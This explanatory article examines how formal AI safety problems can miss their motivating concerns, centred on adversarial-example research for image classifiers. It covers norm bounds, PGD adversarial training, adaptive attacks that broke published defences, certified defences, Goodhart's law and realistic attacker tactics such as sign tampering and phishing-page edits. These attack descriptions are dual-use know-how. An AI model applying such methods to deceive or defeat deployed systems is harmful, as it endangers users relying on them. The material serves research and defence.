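# Precise AI safety problems that missed the concern behind them

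## What a formal safety problem is and how it can miss its purpose

AI safety research begins with worries stated in ordinary language: an AI system might resist shutdown, a criminal might trick an image classifier, a language model might help somebody build a weapon. Since the 2010s, researchers have restated several of these worries as exact problems, each with a definition, a score or a theorem, and worked on those. Some of that work reduced the original worry. In other cases researchers made steady progress on the exact problem, occasionally reaching a proof, but the worry remained about as serious as before. This can happen even when the mathematics is correct, because the exact problem may not capture the original worry.

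Bicycle theft illustrates the terms. The *motivating concern* is the real-world harm that somebody wants to prevent, in this case people returning to the rack to find their bicycles gone. A *formal problem* is stated so exactly that a proof or a score can settle whether anyone has solved it, such as designing a lock that one person with bolt cutters cannot open in five minutes. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about, such as the number of minutes a lock lasts in the laboratory. A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, such as the assumption that a lone thief wants the bicycle, knows the make of the lock and carries only bolt cutters.

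*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system err. It treats the threat model as part of the defence and argues that, without one, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the system's memory. Scores also need a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because the rate for a hidden trigger planted during training measures a different risk from the rate for a visible patch that degrades a robot's performance.

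### Why researchers formalize a concern

Two groups that both claim to have made a model safer cannot tell who did better until they agree on a measure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some benchmarks for attacks on language models count verbatim copying of copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The overall score then mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's choices about what to permit. Schwinn and colleagues would rather researchers tested one type of harm at a time, so that different teams can measure the same thing.

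An exact statement also makes proof possible, which matters most for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion uses has a just over 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from one that never fails. A deliberate search for the worst case may find the failure. A proof about the worst case settles whether the system can fail, but only in the cases the definition covers.

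Exact problems are also easy to share among researchers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers that defended classifiers under much the same rules, and took the number as a sign that quantifiable rules encourage follow-up work. Their main argument, however, is that those rules match no specific security concern. In more theoretical work, researchers often divide a vague topic into open problems that different people can work on separately.

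Work on a formal problem can fail to solve the problem as defined. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Such failures are serious but ordinary, and the exact definition helped others expose them. The harder cases are those where the solution is correct but misses the concern behind the problem.

### Four ways a correct solution can fail its purpose

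A formal safety problem can miss its purpose in several ways, and a single case can show more than one. The formal adversary may be weaker than the real one. The formal agent may be unlike the systems people build. The measured quantity may stop tracking the concern once somebody optimizes it. The formal property may be about the wrong object.

A thief with an angle grinder can defeat a lock that passed a bolt-cutter test. Spam filters can fail in the same way. A spammer has no reason to make only minimal changes to a legitimate message, since any message will do if it gets the advertisement through. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a spam image that its maker composed from scratch to evade detection. A filter proven to resist small alterations could meet its specification and still let that image in.

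A threat model can also assume too strong an attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares six much-studied attacks with the practice of 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six threat models applied somewhere, but researchers often granted the attacker information that real attackers seldom have. Overestimating the attacker wastes effort or leads people to reject less demanding defences that would have been enough, but a defence that withstands the stronger attacker still works against the real one, whereas a defence designed for too weak an attacker may fail outright.

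The second kind of miss is common in theoretical work on AI agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could generate its observations so far, each representing a possible environment, and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length, so that simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, and it stands outside the world it acts on, like a person at a games console. A real system is smaller than its environment, is made of the same stuff and can reason about itself.

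That difference breaks steps that look harmless. To compare two actions, an agent can ask what would follow if it took each. Suppose it knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will not take action A. The probability of A is then zero, and the probability of any result B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant also construct an agent that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what each choice yields. Given enough time it takes the five. It can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, and the statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten. A theorem about ideal agents may therefore be valid and still leave open whether anything like it holds for a machine. This bears on safety directly, because Demski and Garrabrant list corrigibility (an AI system's disposition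 to accept correction and shutdown by its operators) among the open problems for agents that are part of their world.

The third kind is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Some algebra shows when this is true. Let *G* be the true goal, *M* the proxy and *D* the discrepancy between them, so that *M* = *G* + *D*. Suppose somebody selects candidates with high *M* from a large pool. If *G* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and equal spread, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. On average, half the score is discrepancy, but selecting for higher scores still raises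 the expected true value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

If *D* has a heavy tail, extreme discrepancies are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The top scores then come mostly from *D*, and the true value of the top scorers can fall back towards the average of the pool. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on this tail. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to the choice of an AI model's parameters. Optimizing a proxy does not always fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also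 defines a case in which the proxy stays informative even at its highest values, and a "benign" case in which the correlation disappears while the goal continues to rise.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three further mechanisms:

- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above its design speed, for instance, and its readings then stop tracking damage.
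- **Causal:** somebody acts on the measure, or on a cause of it, in a way that cuts its link to the goal. A teacher who changes the grades has taught nobody anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI version: longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but training that rewards length yields longer answers of the same quality.
- **Adversarial:** people with other goals exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

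A proxy can be close to the true goal on average and still fail when optimized. In a comment under the essay *Why Agent Foundations*, the essayist attributes Goodhart problems to poor generalization rather than approximation. If a proxy is within a small distance ε of the true goal in every possible case, then the candidate that maximizes the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε, however hard one optimizes. The danger comes from proxies that were close in the cases people examined but are far off in others.

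*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars, where a common proxy is how well a model predicts what human drivers do. Model A predicts slightly better on wide, empty roads, and model B responds better to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, the average score can rank A first even though A is catastrophically worse at what passengers care about. The paper also gives an exception, in which the score and the goal coincide because the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success. Whether the score matches the goal is a pressing question in 2026 because AI agents now do research themselves, and they do it best where a program can score success. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the importance of Goodhart effects to how much people optimize a proxy, and these agents can do a great deal of this optimization.

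The last kind of miss occurs because most theorems are about one component, while most safety concerns are about a deployed system with people around it. Proving a property of a bicycle lock, for example, doesn't stop a thief from unbolting the wheel and taking it. Gilmer and colleagues discuss hidden voice commands, which are sounds that people cannot understand but that a home device obeys. The formal problem here would be to build a speech recognizer that never mistakes such sounds for commands. The designer could instead leave the recognizer as it is and make the device notify the user whenever it receives a command.

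### Necessary but not sufficient, or irrelevant

Every formal problem differs from the concern that motivated it, so showing a difference proves little. How much the difference matters depends on whether solving the problem is required to remove the concern, or at least helps. A formal problem is *necessary but not sufficient* when nobody can remove the concern without solving it, but solving it isn't enough. It is *irrelevant* when people could remove the concern without solving it, and solving it would bring them no closer. Some problems fall in between because solving them would help, but there are other ways to remove the concern.

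Carlini and colleagues make the best-known claim of the first sort. They concede that norm-bounded robustness, which means robustness to input changes within a fixed mathematical distance, is "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. But they argue that a system without it will almost certainly lack robustness in more realistic settings too. If the real attacker can do everything the formal attacker can do and more, then the real attacker can defeat any system that the formal attacker can.

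The argument is sound where its premise holds, but the premise can fail in two ways. Real attackers may lack something the formal attacker has, such as full knowledge of the model, and the survey of practitioners suggests that this is common. A vulnerable component also may not make the whole system vulnerable. For example, the voice assistant that announces every command can be tolerably safe even with a fragile recognizer. Solving a formal problem can therefore be necessary to secure a classifier but not to secure the product that uses it.

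Gilmer and colleagues also object that many of the defences they reviewed made the classifier worse on ordinary inputs. This makes attacks easier for anyone who can keep submitting ordinary inputs until one is misclassified. Progress on one necessary condition for security can therefore leave a system less secure if it worsens another condition that matters more.

### Research problems and threat models

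Part of the dispute is about what the work was for. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Catherine Olsson separated two reasons to care about adversarial examples: as an unsolved research problem and as a real-world threat model. If an image classifier changes its answer because of an edit no human can see, that is a puzzle about what the classifier has learned, even if no criminal would exploit it. Treating the same flaw as a real-world threat requires a claim about what criminals would do. Olsson thought machine-learning experts usually know the difference but journalists and policy people often miss it.

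She took the idea from theoretical work on agents, where the same confusion arises. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the problems of embedded agency as an "intellectual puzzle" rather than an "instrumental strategy". Readers who assume the latter tend to link each research problem to a particular accident. The essay rejects that link and says that nobody at MIRI expected real systems to cause harm by being "too Bayesian".

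Rejecting a research problem just because no realistic attacker fits it would therefore be unfair. A fairer test is whether anything learned from it carries over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues apply that test to the norm-bounded problem, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might generalize. They judged that by 2018 the best solutions amounted to optimizing the toy problem's own metric and seemed not to transfer to other threat models. Ian Goodfellow, an author of both the critique and the toy problem, added in a separate note that research on small changes can still be useful basic research where it reveals how deep networks work or fail, and that it may have security implications later.

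## Robustness to small image perturbations: the formal problem and its results

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "dog" or "bus". The label should stay the same after a change too small to see, because the picture still shows the same thing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could find a change this small that produced a wrong label.

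They posed the search as a minimization. Given an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, find the smallest change *r* that produces the wrong label:

minimize ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where ‖*r*‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an optimizer that trades the size of the change against the network's *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from a given label. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

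Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The flaw also extended beyond a single network. Adversarial examples built for one small network fooled a second, of a different size, 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat larger random noise never fooled the second network.

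Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one if each pushes the sum the same way. This suggested a fast attack, in which the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, then moves every value by a small amount ε in that direction. They also trained a network on such examples, which reduced its errors on ordinary digits.

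### The rules and the norm bound

Most later research on defences shared a set of rules that Gilmer and colleagues wrote out as formulas. The attacker receives an image *x* with true label *y*, drawn at random from the data, and may add any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε. The best choice is the one that raises the loss *L* most:

δ* = argmax *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The defender's score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Because this is an average over images, it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular image correctly.

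The limit ε is the *norm bound*, and its meaning depends on the norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance mentioned above, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some papers use L0, the number of values changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ bound of 8/255. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each value by at most 8 levels. Changing all of them by 8 gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Researchers also test CIFAR-10 with an L2 bound of 0.5, which allows a smaller total change but would let the attacker change a single value by 127 levels.

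### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned these rules into a training method. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training images. They minimized the average worst-case loss instead:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's job and the outer minimization is the defender's. For CIFAR-10 the procedure ran as follows:

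1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the limit of 8 levels per value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original.
3. Do this seven times.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels, and take the next batch.

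The repeated attack in the middle is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD resists any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

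The fourth step needs justification, since lowering the loss at one altered image could raise it at another. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, following the gradient at the worst point lowers the worst-case loss. These neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. The worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

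The results depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at this bound, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. The results also depended on network size, since some small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class. The group's best CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

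### Broken defences and why the scores were upper bounds

Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network with attacks of increasing strength. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy fell only because the stronger attacks found perturbations that caused errors on more of the images.

True robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under *every* allowed perturbation. An attack can fail to find a perturbation that changes a picture's label even when one exists, so accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and usually higher than it. Someone relying on the classifier would want a lower bound.

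Many defences relied on this gap, usually without their inventors noticing. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classification. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. The misclassified images still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed to beat a specific defence that the attacker has seen.

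Defences that tried to detect altered images had a similar weakness. A detector can learn the statistical pattern in the images that any fixed attack produces. But as Gilmer and colleagues point out, there is no fixed pattern to learn once the attacker can take the detector into account.

Adaptive attacks broke many of the 18 defences that Gilmer and colleagues counted as overturned in 2018. Two years later Florian Tramèr and three colleagues circumvented thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks. A defender's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. Robustness may still be possible, and adversarial training held up much better than most of its rivals.

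Some false claims could be spotted from the published numbers. An attacker who can see inside a network can do anything that an attacker without that access can, so they should never do worse. Gilmer and colleagues use the term *hardness inversion* for cases where a paper reports higher robustness against the stronger attacker, and treat it as a sign that the stronger attack got stuck. Checking for this catches some poor evaluations, but a defence can pass the check and still be weak.

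RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces the problem by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. Its scores are still upper bounds on robustness. Researchers can tune their defences against a fixed set of attacks, so the leaderboard's maintainers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

### Randomized smoothing and other certificates

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label. Checking this exactly for an ordinary network is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and they propose a method that does not analyse the network.

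It builds a new classifier from an existing one. To label a picture, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the original network to label each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let *p*A be the probability of the most common label and *p*B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

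*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could use this much to change a single value by 163 levels or a thousand values by about 5 levels each, and the label would stay the same.

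The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When the attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know only that the original network labels 90% of the cloud correctly, so we have to assume the worst arrangement of the other 10%. In that arrangement, the mislabelled copies all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker shifts the cloud directly toward it. A shift of 0.5 is one standard deviation, which leaves the boundary 0.28 standard deviations away and 61% of the copies correctly labelled. At a shift of 0.64 the correct share falls to 50%, and beyond that the majority flips. The same argument shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the original network might actually have this boundary.

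In practice one can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Sampling also limits the certified radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that *p*A is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.91, so a hundred times the computation increases it by roughly 55%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

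Noise also makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 3 they needed more noise. They certified 12% of test images, and the classifier labelled 44% of unaltered images correctly.

The main alternative builds the guarantee into the network. A function has *Lipschitz constant* *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. If a network's constant is 1 and its top score leads the next by 0.9, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.9/√2, again about 0.64, can change the label. Computing this takes one ordinary run of the network, without sampling, and the guarantee is certain. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that engineers can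 bound an ordinary network's constant by multiplying together the constants of its layers, but the product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost nothing. They therefore have to constrain each layer and train the network to produce wide leads.

Either method proves only that the classifier's label won't change under small changes to the image, so a cat mislabeled as a dog can also be certified. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves the required radius. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

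### Results by 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack has risen steadily. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017, and a 2019 model in RobustBench's collection reached 59.53%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports AutoAttack scores for 98 models on the leaderboard, with an average of 53.44% and a high of 75.28% for a network called MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model in first place, so MeanSparse's score is a record for one set of attacks, and it may not be the most robust network.

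Certified accuracy has risen too. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation needed to keep a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 during training, which let them build networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this type had fewer than 32 million.

| Result | Largest allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
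| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | L∞, 8/255 | 87.3% | at most 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, from Bunzel | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | at most 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | at least 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | at least 55.8% |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | L2, 1.0 | 57% | at least 37%, with high confidence |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | at least 22.4% |

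The certified CIFAR-10 figures look better than they are because the allowed changes are so small. An L2 certificate also gives an L∞ guarantee, since a perturbation that moves each of 3,072 values by at most *t* has an L2 norm of at most √3072 × *t*. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this kind of conversion as a way to get some of the best L∞ guarantees available. Converted this way, the larger radius in the table, 108/255, covers changes of about 2 levels per value. Covering 8 levels would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times as large. At the bound most researchers use, these proofs therefore cover much less than what attacks fail to break.

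On ImageNet, the newer network certifies fewer images at radius 1 than smoothing did in 2019. The comparison is a little unfair to Hu and colleagues, whose guarantee is exact and needs only one run of the network. Still, at 22.4% certified, nearly four in five images are either misclassified or lack a proof. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of older image networks. Transformers, the design behind modern language models and many vision systems, have attention layers that multiply parts of the input by one another, so a change in the input can have an unbounded effect on the output.

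Robust networks also still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 of them with conventional networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their accuracy was on average 12 points lower than that of the best conventional network and 7.6 points lower than that of a conventional network with the same or a similar design. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how much robustness reduces accuracy, though for more than half of all the models Bunzel had to use a related design because the same one wasn't available. MeanSparse misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, 5.9 points more than the best conventional network, which misclassifies 0.5%.

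The results also depend heavily on the chosen ε. For one small network design, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%. Some decline is inevitable because, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who can change every value by slightly more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier can label. But an ε of 32/255 allows only a quarter of that change.

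Even a limit of 8/255 is too loose for a perfect score to be possible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered, and the participants classified about 90% correctly. In most of the remaining cases, the original label no longer fit the picture. The human study was small, so the 90% ceiling is approximate, but it is consistent with how accuracy rose as the researchers varied model size, data and computing power. They concluded that existing techniques could not solve the problem even with infinite computing power. Part of the remaining shortfall on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the definition, which assumes that a change of 8 levels never alters what a picture shows.

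## What realistic attackers do instead of small perturbations

Under the rules behind these scores, an attacker receives a random picture and may hardly change it. Many papers that defended classifiers under these rules gave security as their reason. So in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an invisible change, and they found no compelling example. A subtle change may help an attacker deny the attack or repeat it for longer before anyone notices. But if that fails, the attacker can make a more obvious change or start from a different picture, and the standard rules forbid both.

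### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
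| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks genuine to people | A banned visitor in disguise walks past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a required payload | A spam image has to show its advertisement, and malware has to run |
| Unconstrained | Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Pirates who stream a fight have to show the same event, but the picture can look different from the original broadcast. They crop it, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers put up with this because they want to see the fight, so the pirates have no reason to hide the changes from them.

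Malware authors don't need to start from a given program. They can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its job, and some already produce viruses that encrypt themselves differently in each copy. At least two defences assumed that the attacker would take a random malicious program and change only a few of the features that the detector measures. Nicholas Carlini (2021), who has broken many published defences, wrote in his slides that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter", where Lp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L∞.

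Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence against small perturbations works when the attacker can make larger changes. They chose the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. When they changed the background freely but left the pixels around each digit's strokes alone, the digits remained legible and the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, used no information about the network and caused an error within six attempts half the time.

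### The stop sign

Papers on these defences often cited the example of an attacker altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. To do this with a small perturbation, the attacker has to compute the perturbation and apply it to a real sign, where it must keep working as the light, distance and angle change. This takes effort and expertise in machine learning, and it may still fail because the attacker probably designed the perturbation on a different model from the one in the car.

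Knocking over a stop sign is much easier than adding a small perturbation to it, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The attack works in any light and from any angle, because there is no longer a sign to recognize. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a stop sign on the ground. An attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign.

A self-driving car has to stay safe when wind blows a sign over, when a junction lacks a sign it should have, and when a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a speed limit on it, so its designers can't rely on the sign classifier alone. Making the classifier resist invisible changes would therefore add little safety, and it could make the car less safe if the defence caused the classifier to misread ordinary signs more often.

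Later tests partly answered the doubt about reliability. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial cars. Some worked every time against one function of one car, but that success didn't carry over to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so hiding the sign for part of the car's approach may have no effect.

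Researchers at UC Irvine (2025), who also tested such attacks, emphasized that putting stickers on signs is cheap and easy. If they are right, the difference in cost is smaller than Gilmer and colleagues supposed. But the stickers are multicoloured and any passer-by can see them, so a defence against invisible changes would not be designed to stop them.

Other published scenarios have similar problems. One paper describes a hypothetical cheque that a machine would misread as a larger amount. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice the mismatch, so the forger might do better with an ordinary forgery that also fools the teller. Another describes a hypothetical number plate that traffic cameras would misread. The misreading would only lead a person to review the photograph, whereas obscuring the plate would stop the reviewer from reading it too.

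### Where pixel distance misleads

Even if a real attacker had to keep a picture looking the same, the norm bound would express that requirement poorly. It excludes some changes that people hardly notice and allows some that alter what the picture shows.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel. Few people would notice, but where black meets white, the shift changes pixel values by 255 levels, while the usual CIFAR-10 bound allows a change of only 8.

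Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite error, in which a change within the bound turns a picture into something else but the classifier gives the same answer as before. They call these pictures *invariance-based* adversarial examples because the classifier fails to respond to a change that matters. They experimented on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations.

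For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within the bound. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

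| Largest allowed change, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | Made by | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of digits, and the successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

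Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network returned the original label for 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is close to random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, and the right answer had changed for many of these pictures.

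Training for robustness also made this error more common. When the program's changes of up to 0.3 led people to give an image a new label, an ordinary network agreed with that label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that bound never did. These percentages come from a small number of images, but the pattern held across a range of training bounds. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

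Choosing ε more carefully only partly solves this. If ε is larger than the smallest change that alters what a given picture shows, a perfectly robust classifier has to ignore a real change. If ε is smaller, the bound leaves out harmless changes such as the one-pixel shift. A better measure of distance would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the pictures correctly. Under a perfect measure, every picture would be closer to pictures of its own class than to those of any other class, so a new picture could be given the label of its nearest neighbour.

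Digits are unusually simple, and the bounds in these experiments are large. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues argue from examples, including one where a change of 16 levels out of 255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. The problem seems much smaller at 8 levels, since people could still classify most of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

### What attackers have done in practice

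In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked what attackers on deployed systems do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords and other details. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small part of the rest. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) gives the counts for 100 pages, some of which used more than one tactic. The most common were restyling the company's name (25), cropping (20),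 leaving out the name (16), leaving out the logo (13) and stretching the logo (11). Anyone with an image editor could make these changes, and phishers have known such tricks for decades.

The sample consists of pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would not include a gradient attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove attackers don't use gradients. An optimized page may look like one made by guesswork, and only its maker could say for certain which it was.

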